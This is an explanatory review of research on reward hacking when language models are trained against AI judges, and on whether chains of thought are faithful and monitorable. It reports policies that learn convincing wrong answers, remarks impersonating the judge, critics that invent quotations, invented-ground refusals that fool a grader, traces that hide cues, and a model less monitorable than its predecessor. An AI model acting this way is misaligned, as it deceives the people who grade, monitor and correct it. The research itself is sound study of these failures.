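Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about their answers to GSM8K word problems. The model answered each of 128 training questions four times and judged its own answers without a reference answer. Zhou then paired an answer the judge accepted with one it rejected, trained the model on the pairs with DPO, and repeated the process. A separate check compared final answers with the known correct ones. Neither the policy nor the judge saw this check, and the training didn't use it.

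After two rounds of training, the judge's approval rate for the 4-billion-parameter model's solutions to 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.716 to 0.938. The model's accuracy, averaged over three runs, was 0.209 before training and 0.202 after. In a longer experiment with five rounds, approval stayed near 0.9 and accuracy remained flat.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's thinking mode and making it return only a final answer and a short trace. The instructions listed the answer before the trace, so the model probably wrote its answer first and then a trace to go with it. When the policies could reason normally, they started at 76–88% accuracy, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points. The headline result, from a single-author preprint, therefore describes a policy working far below its ability on easy problems. It shows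 how badly the process can go wrong but is weak evidence of how often that happens.

A control experiment shows that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. When the verdicts determined the pairs, approval rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. When exact matches to the right answer determined the pairs, using the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap moved by less than 1 point.

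After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before. They had a clean structure and faulty arithmetic, so a penalty on length or odd formatting would not have caught them.

Chance also affects whether a model learns to write convincing wrong solutions. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, approval rose by 16 to 21 points without any gain in accuracy. In the other two, approval didn't rise.

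### Where the gap comes from

Let a be the policy's accuracy. The judge accepts a share FPR of wrong answers (the false-positive rate) and rejects a share FNR of right ones. Its approval rate p is then

p = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a) FPR

and subtracting a from both sides gives the gap between approval and accuracy:

p − a = (1 − a) FPR − a FNR

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 20.9%. As a judge, it accepted 96.4% of the right answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones. Accepted right answers therefore made up 20.1% of all answers (0.209 × 0.964) and accepted wrong answers made up 51.5% (0.791 × 0.651), which gives the approval rate of 71.6%. Only 28% of the accepted answers were correct (0.201 / 0.716).

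The gap was already about 0.51 before training, which widened it to 0.74. Most of the final gap therefore comes from using a lenient judge on a policy that is usually wrong. But training did make the judge's approval a nearly useless sign of correctness. In the run for which Zhou gives full figures, the false-positive rate reached 0.906, so only about 21% of accepted answers were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random would have done.

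The gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed 1 − a, where a is the policy's accuracy, because approval cannot exceed 100%. Zhou presents this bound as a falsifiable prediction, but it is true by definition. In the experiments, the gap came close to the bound when accuracy was low, reaching 0.735 out of a possible 0.791. A policy that is right 84% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.16. The danger is therefore greatest on problems the policy usually fails, which are also the problems where developers most want training to help.

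### Why a panel of judges did not help

An obvious precaution is to use a different judge. Zhou had judges from other model families, and larger ones from the same family, grade the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers from before and after training. The judges did not change between the two sets of answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Right answers accepted, before → after |
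|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| First three, all must accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

The policy had trained only on its own verdicts, but after training every other judge also accepted a larger share of its wrong answers. The panel of three, which accepts an answer only if all its members do, was barely stricter than Llama alone. It accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, compared with the 47% expected if the judges had made their mistakes independently, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

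Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge responds to one shared signal, how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to pass a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, then no rule for combining the verdicts can reject the most plausible wrong answers, as long as an extra acceptance never counts against an answer. This conclusion depends on the judges looking for much the same thing. Guan and Du's specialised judges, which checked different aspects of a solution, did better than repeated votes by a general judge, so a panel of specialised judges might accept fewer convincing wrong answers, though Zhou didn't test one.

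Using the panel's verdicts as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. For a 14-billion-parameter judge that had no role in the training, the share rose from 56% to 85%.

### The same effect without training

Selecting programs by a judge's verdicts can widen the gap between approval and correctness even without training the policy. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judge them itself. With one program per problem, the approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 points. When the system chose an approved program from all 16, the gap was 59 points. Part of this increase is automatic, because a larger pool is more likely to contain at least one program that the judge approves. But the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

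The judge's instructions mattered as much as its ability. When Llama 3.1 8B judged the same programs under both a strict and a lenient instruction, the gap was −11 points with the strict one and +72 points with the lenient one.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a case where only a prompt changed. A judge model rated code quality from 1 to 5, and another model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole marking guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned no usable ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 each time. The constant 3 happened to reduce the average error against the reference scores from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the new prompt. The fault was in that software rather than in the judge's own judgments, but the optimizer exploited it in the same way. Wahi now lets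 mechanical checks overrule the judge's approval.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's best remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and to accept only a match. On a subset of 128 problems, this cut the false-positive rate to 1.2%. The rate was still 71.9% when Zhou only told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure. The judge could see the candidate in both cases. When Zhou hid the candidate and used the full test set, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

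The reason is easy to state. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the problems that the policy got wrong:

FPR ≤ 1 − solve accuracy

The judge in this experiment solved 93% of the problems, so the limit was 0.07. The measured rate was even lower because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ.

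Zhou infers that the judge at 0.719, far above the limit, had let the candidate's answer influence its own. That is plausible, but the standard judge may simply have done little working, because it had only 256 tokens for its verdict and its format put the score before the explanation. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that answered first had 2,048 tokens, enough to reason at length. Some of the benefit of answering first may therefore come from working through the problem, regardless of what the judge has already seen.

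The conditions were also unusually favourable. The judge and the policy were the same model, but the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the restricted policy solved 21%. A developer would rarely restrict the policy this way, and without the restriction, the two would tend to fail on the same problems.

If the model that wrote the candidates for the HMMT problem also judged them by solving it afresh, it would presumably reach the wrong answer, 576, about 52% of the time and the right one about 35% of the time, as the candidates did. It would therefore accept a wrong candidate more often than a right one. Averaging many such verdicts would amount to a majority vote, which also chooses 576.

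On the programming problems, solving each problem first made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The gap after selecting from 16 programs rose from 59 to 64 points. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap fell from 38 to 23 points, and it was no smaller than that with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

The method also needs an answer that a computer can match. Proofs and essays have no such answer, and Zhou leaves them to future work. Even in mathematics, a judge that calculated 40 km/h itself would accept trace C as readily as trace A.

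Used as a training reward, a judge that solved the problems without seeing the candidates prevented the inflation. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat. Training on exact matches had added only 3 points in this set-up, though, so there was little room for improvement.

### How much the judge's quality matters

A stronger judge should be harder to fool, but it isn't obvious whether this depends on the judge's own quality or on how much better it is than the policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two with 12 combinations of policy and judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on GSM8K problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and didn't change during training. Each judge read a problem and a solution, then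 gave a one-word verdict on whether the final answer was correct, without reasoning first. How strongly it favored "Yes" over "No" determined the reward.

Wang measured the judge's discrimination before training by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The depth of hacking is the increase in the false-positive rate as a share of the largest possible increase:

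h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR₀ is the rate before training. If a judge goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60%, h is 0.5. The table shows the seven judges paired with the smaller policy, whose accuracy was 33% before training. Approval and accuracy come from 200 test problems, while the depth comes from training samples in steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | AUC before training | Depth of hacking | Approval, before → after | Accuracy after |
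|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 47% → 58% | 33% |

None of the 12 combinations raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. By the end of training, OLMo-2 1B approved nearly every answer the policy gave, but only 2% of them were correct.

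Wang then repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward, to test whether the recipe could improve these policies at all. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges were probably why it had failed to improve. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under a judge may have had another cause, such as the short training. The recipe alone doesn't explain the sharp falls in accuracy under weak judges, since the smaller policy still scored 32% after training on correct answers.

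The accuracy of the solutions that the policy wrote during training was a misleading sign of progress. It rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang checked four of these combinations and found that the policy's random samples had mostly moved closer to the answers it was already most likely to give. For example, after 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's random samples were 23 points more accurate, but its most likely answers had improved by only 3.5 points, which was within the margin of error.

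Judges with a higher AUC tended to be hacked less deeply, with a correlation of −0.69 between AUC and the depth of hacking across the 12 combinations (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats the combinations as independent, although they share judges and policies. Across model families, a judge's size was a poor predictor of the depth of hacking, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

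The evidence on the judge's lead over the policy is inconclusive. In one planned comparison, the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge reached a hacking depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge, although the 3-billion-parameter judge had the bigger lead over its policy. That counts against the idea that the lead determines how quickly hacking develops, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of the lead from that of AUC. Wang also tried to predict the depth of hacking for three new judges from measurements made before training. The chosen measure did no better than AUC, and with only three judges, a random ranking has a one in six chance of being correct.

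The strongest judge accepted one solution with a simple addition error. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly gave Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The judge scored the solution 0.82 out of 1. Arithmetic errors like this are a minority. Wang and an AI agent read 220 accepted solutions and found that the first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step, in 127 cases, faulty arithmetic in 54, and a misread quantity in 28.

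A judge that could write out the sum before answering might well have caught this error, so the results may not carry over to judges that reason. The study also covers only small models and one set of easy problems, with two to four runs per combination. It is another single-author preprint. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang reports checking the results. The study's main strength is that Wang specified most of the tests before running them and reported the ones that failed.

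### Larger models and judges that reason

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same failure in much more capable models. The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and both could reason before answering. The math problems resembled those of AIME. The judge solved about 67% of the test problems itself, and the policy's accuracy was slightly lower at the start.

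Training on the judge's verdicts at first raised test accuracy, which peaked at about 73%, compared with 77% for a policy trained on the correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. This result is less bleak than that of either small-model study, because the policy learned some mathematics before it learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. But a developer would need the correct answers to detect the peak, and could then train on those answers without the judge.

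The hacking was also cruder than in the small models. The policy learned to add remarks that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions at once. Pairwise judging is often better at picking the best solution from a fixed pool, but as a training reward it led to faster reward hacking than judging one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. They report this only briefly. It probably happens because a comparison always rewards whichever solution looks better, even when both are wrong. Evidence that a ranking method picks good solutions from a pool is therefore not enough to recommend it for training.

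Their remedy was to add a critic, played by the same model. The model writes a solution, then argues in another turn that the solution is wrong, and the judge reads both. If the solution receives a reward r, the critic receives 1 − r. With the critic, accuracy peaked about 2 points higher, closing 45% of the gap to training on correct answers, and stayed near the peak. However, training with the critic also used a learning rate four times lower, which alone could have delayed the hacking.

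The critic also learned to fool the judge. Without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think hacking is the default outcome of debate unless something restrains the players. In their main experiments, limits of up to 150 words were enough, but they left the critic little room to explain a subtle error.

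Making this judge answer first would offer only weak protection. It solves about two thirds of the problems, so its false-positive rate could still reach about a third, and probably more on the problems that the policy gets wrong.

Judges that reason may fail in a different way. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used general requests with no single right answer, so the researchers treated the verdicts of a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the truth. They trained smaller judges to imitate it and then used those judges to train policies. Judges that gave a score directly produced the familiar pattern, in which the training judge's scores rose while the large model's fell. With judges that reasoned first, the policies scored well with both the training judge and the large model.

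When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, though, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the large model by refusing requests on invented grounds and then adding an assessment that approved of the refusal. This exploit was more general than the easy ones that better judging had removed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark judged by a different model, GPT-4.1.

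The two kinds of judge had agreed with the large model almost equally well on a fixed test set, so developers could hardly have predicted from that test how differently they would behave in training. Measuring a judge's accuracy before using it in training still seems useful, given Wang's correlation, but Liu and colleagues' result suggests that developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

### Training with a judge that has to answer to something else

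In the failures above, nothing outside the judge corrected its verdicts during training. Two systems that did better both had some outside correction.

V1-PairRL, the training method of Singh and colleagues, teaches one model to write programs and to compare them. Hidden tests decide the reward in both roles. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. As a judge, the model gives two programs scores v between 0 and 1, and its reward depends on how close they are to the test results y, which are 0 or 1:

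r = ½ Σ (1 − |v − y|), counting only scores within 0.2 of y

A judge that gives 0.9 to a correct program and 0.1 to a wrong one earns 0.9. One that gives both 0.5 earns nothing.

Without the cut-off, the model learned to give everything a middling score, because two scores of 0.5 would earn a guaranteed 0.5, as much as an uninformed guess earns on average. The model could also make judging easier by writing empty or obviously broken programs, which are easy to mark as wrong. Singh and colleagues prevented this by using only pairs with at least one correct program. So even a judge trained on true labels can corrupt the policy if the two share a network and the policy's bad work increases the judge's reward.

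With both safeguards, the 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy on three benchmarks was 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than that of a model trained only to write programs, even though it practised on half as many solutions per problem. When it selected from 16 of its own programs on LiveCodeBench, it reached 53.9%, compared with 47.4% for a version trained to judge programs one at a time. This is good evidence that learning to judge can help a model solve problems, but it doesn't show that a judge can replace the tests, because the judge's verdicts never decided the policy's reward.

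DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closer to that. Its policy's reward did come from a judge, which Shao and colleagues first trained on proofs marked by mathematicians. The judge's reward was higher the closer its score was to the expert's, so it could still be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right low score while citing faults that weren't there. The researchers therefore trained a second judge, again on expert marks, to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first judge's reward by the second's rating.

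The average rating of the first judge's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in the accuracy of its scores. But the second judge supplied both those ratings and the reward, so some of the increase could come from judge hacking.

The policy also had to assess its own proofs. Leaving aside a check on format, its reward was

R = 0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z

where R_Y is the judge's score for the proof. R_Z is the accuracy of the policy's own score multiplied by the rating of its self-assessment. Suppose the judge finds a fatal flaw and gives the proof 0. A policy that claimed the proof was perfect earns nothing, while one that identified the flaw can earn 0.24. A correct proof that the policy recognises as correct earns 1. The policy does best by finding and fixing its own errors, as long as the judge can find them too.

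The judge also had to improve as the policy did. As the proofs got better, Shao and colleagues collected new ones whose errors were harder to spot and had the judge analyse each several times. If enough analyses found a fault that the second judge confirmed, the proof got the lowest score those analyses had given it. If the second judge confirmed no faults, the proof got full marks. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

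Mathematicians gave the policy's competition proofs high marks, which is the best evidence that it hadn't merely learned to get high scores from its judge. But those proofs came from a long search that used the judge heavily, so their quality isn't due to training alone. Shao and colleagues also don't report results for a policy trained without the second judge or without the updates, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

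## Evidence on whether chains of thought are faithful

Traces A and D have the same text, so only an experiment can show which model took its answer from a hint. Researchers can change the prompt, change the trace, or examine the model's activations while it writes.

### What each test can establish

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe the usual version of the cue test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a cue added to the prompt that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to that option, a second model reads the new trace and decides whether it acknowledges the cue. If it doesn't, the trace counts as unfaithful. The test ignores questions on which the model didn't switch.

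Suppose a hint of 45 km/h makes the model change its answer to the average-speed problem from 40 to 45, and the new trace averages the two speeds without mentioning the hint. The trace has left out something that affected the answer. But the test doesn't show whether the rest of the trace is faithful, and it can only detect influences the researchers thought to plant.

Truncation and corruption tests change the trace instead. A researcher could cut trace A off after its first calculation, the two hours for the outward leg, and ask for the answer immediately. If the model still gives 40, the later steps probably made no difference. To corrupt the trace, the researcher could change the two hours to three and let the model continue. A model that works from its written steps would then divide 120 km by 4 hours and get 30 km/h. A model that still answers 40 may not be using the trace, or it may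 have detected and corrected the error. An answer of 30 shows that the altered step mattered, but the model could still be relying on something it didn't write down.

The third approach is to look for the point at which the model settles on an answer. Researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the final answer from the model's activations partway through the trace. If a probe can predict 40 before the model has written any steps, the information was available early, and the trace may be a justification after the fact. But a probe can detect information that the model isn't using, and a model may lean towards one answer and later change it. To show that the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene. Tutek and colleagues (2025), whose method Zaman and Srivastava apply, train a model to forget one reasoning step and check whether this changes the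 answer it gives when it doesn't write a trace.

Settling on an answer early doesn't prove that a trace is unfaithful either. Lanham, Chen and colleagues point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful. A model might work out the three hours of travel internally and then write down the same calculation. But early settling does remove one reason to trust the trace, because text written after the answer is settled can't have shaped it.

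### The early results

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), an influential cue test, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples that favoured a particular answer. According to Lanham and colleagues' summary, the models' answers followed the bias, while their traces gave other reasons and never referred to the biased examples. Turpin and colleagues had designed the prompts to mislead, so the test showed that unfaithful traces occur but did not measure how common they are in ordinary use.

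Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at the AI company Anthropic, wanted evidence from more ordinary conditions. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged about four sentences. They cut each trace off before its first sentence and after each sentence, and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as it did after the full trace.

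They summarised each task by the area over the resulting curve, or AOC. If the model always gives its final answer from the start, the AOC is 0. If it does so 40% of the time with no reasoning, and this rises in a straight line to 100%, the AOC is 0.3. A higher AOC means the answer depended more on the trace. The table shows five of the eight tasks.

| Task | Accuracy, without → with trace | AOC, truncation | AOC, added mistakes |
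|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% → 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% → 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% → 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% → 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% → 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On AQuA, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On OpenBookQA and ARC Easy it did so less than 10% of the time, probably because the model could answer most of these questions without it. A trace can also change answers often while hardly improving accuracy, as it did on LogiQA.

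For the last column, another model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%, the right answer. When 24% was changed to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The altered trace changed its answer from right to wrong, even though 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

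Lanham and colleagues also tested whether traces might help for reasons other than their meaning. To check whether extra tokens help by giving the model more time to compute, they replaced the trace with rows of dots, which gave no gain in accuracy. To check whether the model encodes information in its choice of words, they paraphrased the trace, which left accuracy almost unchanged. For this model, the benefit seemed to come from the meaning of the traces.

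Reliance on the trace also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, larger models relied less on their traces, and all models relied less on them when there were fewer numbers to add. Models seem to rely less on the trace when they can do the task easily without it.

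*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports Anthropic's cue test on later models that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the finding as an admission rate below 20%. Earlier in 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* had reported that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models, across several types of cue. These findings are compatible because reasoning models can mention cues more often than other models and still not mention them most of the time.

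### An omitted cue and an idle trace

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often leave cues out of their chains of thought but dispute what this shows. They repeated the cue test with three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of cue. In every combination, at least 80% of the traces in which the model switched its answer did not mention the cue. When the cue was a tag in the prompt's metadata or a black square beside an option, nearly all of these traces omitted it.

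They then applied other tests to the traces that had failed. Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer for more than 20% of them in many settings, and for 60% in one. The forgetting test found at least one step that mattered in half or more of the Llama 3.2 3B traces it could evaluate. Many of these traces therefore had some effect on the answer. But at a rate of 20%, four in five answers stayed the same without the trace, and some of the others may have changed only because three dots are a strange input.

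They also argue that the traces are incomplete because an explanation has to leave things out. They sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the cue. With the professor cue, this chance approached 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16. The two Llama models stayed below 0.5, and more samples made little difference for the other two kinds of cue.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A model that relied on the cue every time and mentioned it 13% of the time would produce the same curve. Zaman and Srivastava attribute the omissions partly to tight length limits, but the extra computation went into more traces, not longer ones. A judge or monitor usually has only one trace to read, so it helps little that another might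 have mentioned the cue.

Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third. They found that traces which never mention a cue can still carry part of its effect to the answer. The average-speed problem shows how this could happen. A hint of 45 might lead the model to write trace B, whose faulty averaging might then produce the answer of 45. The trace would correctly show how the averaging led to the answer but leave out the hint that led the model to average that way. It would contain what someone needed to correct the solution, but not what they needed to tell whether the model copies hints.

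### Correct answers with invalid traces

None of these tests checks whether the written steps are right, which is hard to do automatically when the steps are in ordinary language. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a set of synthetic school mathematics problems in which a program can identify exactly which quantities depend on which.

In one iGSM problem, the task is to find how many organs a salt marsh contains. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). The number of manatees in each marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as each marsh has manatees. Arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, so 39 becomes 16. Each marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 16 organs, and each marsh has 21 × 16 = 14.

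The program checks that each step uses exactly the quantities the problem requires, and that the trace has already defined them. It also checks that the arithmetic is right and that the trace ends with the requested quantity. Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several levels.

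| Operations needed | Accuracy | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On problems like those in training, a correct answer almost always came with a valid reasoning trace. On longer problems, a correct answer became steadily weaker evidence of a valid trace, even though nobody had given the model a reason to hide anything. Training the model for twice as long made little difference.

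At 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers (31.6%) had invalid traces. The program couldn't parse 352 of these, so their reasoning might have been good or bad. In another 234, a step used the wrong quantities but got the right value, as when a trace adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands. A human marker might accept that, because the problem says the two numbers are equal. In 143, a step got a wrong value that didn't affect the answer, usually because a later step multiplied it by zero. So only about 6% of the correct answers demonstrably went through a wrong number. The program can also accept invalid traces, because it doesn't check whether a step should add its quantities or multiply them. At 23 operations, 109 traces passed every check but had wrong answers.

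Puduppully and colleagues say they didn't measure faithfulness. Their result concerns justification and is fairly damaging, since over half of the invalid traces at the hardest level had no fault a reader could find without going back to the problem.

Puduppully and colleagues also examined whether models skip unnecessary steps, which a judge might well reward as a sign of good reasoning. Models trained on iGSM usually skip quantities that the question doesn't need, and earlier researchers took this as evidence of planning. But when Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated everything, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. When they asked the original model about an intermediate quantity instead, such as the number of glands in the manatee problem, it sometimes carried on towards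 the old question's answer. This happened in only 3.7% of correctly answered problems with 20 operations, but nearly all the surplus steps lay on the path to the old answer. The original model's traces lacked unnecessary steps at least partly because of habits it had learned in training.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

The strongest case for trusting traces concerns problems that a model can't solve without them. When a calculation is too long for a single pass through the network, the model has to store its intermediate results somewhere, most obviously in the text. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, and Puduppully and colleagues report that the title states the main finding. On this view, a model's failure to mention a hint in an easy multiple-choice question is weak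 evidence about tasks that require long reasoning, because the model didn't need its trace to answer the easy question.

The iGSM experiments partly support this. Puduppully and colleagues trained some further models on traces in which the opening sentences' tokens were randomly shuffled, and others on traces from a different problem or on answers alone.

| Traces in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
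|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, so the two lowest-scoring models showed almost no ability to solve long problems. Both did well on short problems, where the model that wrote traces for the wrong problem scored slightly lower than the one that wrote none. Its traces did not help it reach its answers, and it did well only because the short problems were easy enough to solve without useful traces.

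The jumbled traces are harder to reconcile with the necessity argument. With 30% of the sentences in its trace jumbled, a model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model with no trace. It clearly needed its trace, yet the trace never passed the checks, and no person could have read the opening. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to the model that learned from valid traces. At 23 operations, its accuracy without a trace would presumably have been close to 18%, and nearly a third of its correct answers came with an invalid trace.

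So a trace can be necessary and still be wrong. If a model needs its trace to reach an answer, there is good reason to think the information it needed is somewhere in the tokens, but that information may not be readable, and some steps may not follow from the ones before. The researchers taught the model to jumble its trace, so the jumbling is poor evidence about how models write by default. They didn't teach it to write invalid steps, and these matter more for ranking. A monitor looking for signs of a plan can probably tolerate a few invalid steps, but a judge can't overlook them when assessing whether a solution is well-justified.

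Training can also teach a model to do without written reasoning on some tasks. Puduppully and colleagues cite work by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), who replaced traces with filler tokens such as dots. Accuracy fell little on a task whose parts a model can compute in parallel, but the filler tokens didn't seem to replace reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Lanham and colleagues' finding that dots don't help therefore applies to a model that hasn't been trained to use them.

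### Monitorability in frontier models

For large commercial models, researchers mostly measure monitorability, or whether a reader of the trace can work out what the model did. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* still listed how to evaluate it as an open question. A few months later, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) proposed having a language model rate traces for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the trace, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. But the ratings are based only on reading the trace, so trace D would get full marks for both.

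Guan, Wang and colleagues built a broader set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) that compares a monitor's conclusions with known facts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its three kinds of test:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether it influenced the answer.
- **Process.** The task has few possible solutions, such as a problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
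- **Outcome property.** The monitor has to predict something measurable about the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

The score, g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. Puduppully and colleagues report that Guan and colleagues found most frontier models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

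In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI stressed that its findings about Astra evading monitors came largely from tests that told the model to do so. It also considered Astra better aligned overall. But the system card also reports a decline in monitorability under ordinary conditions, when the model was not told to evade monitors.

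Astra scored lower than Sol at most trace lengths when the monitor read only the trace. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter traces, some of them nearly or completely empty, that lacked the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed at greater lengths and almost closed in several tests. The exceptions were a test involving destructive actions and another involving health questions that included a patient's opinion. In both, the researchers' change affected Astra's answers, but the trace contained what looked like an independent reason, much as trace D does.

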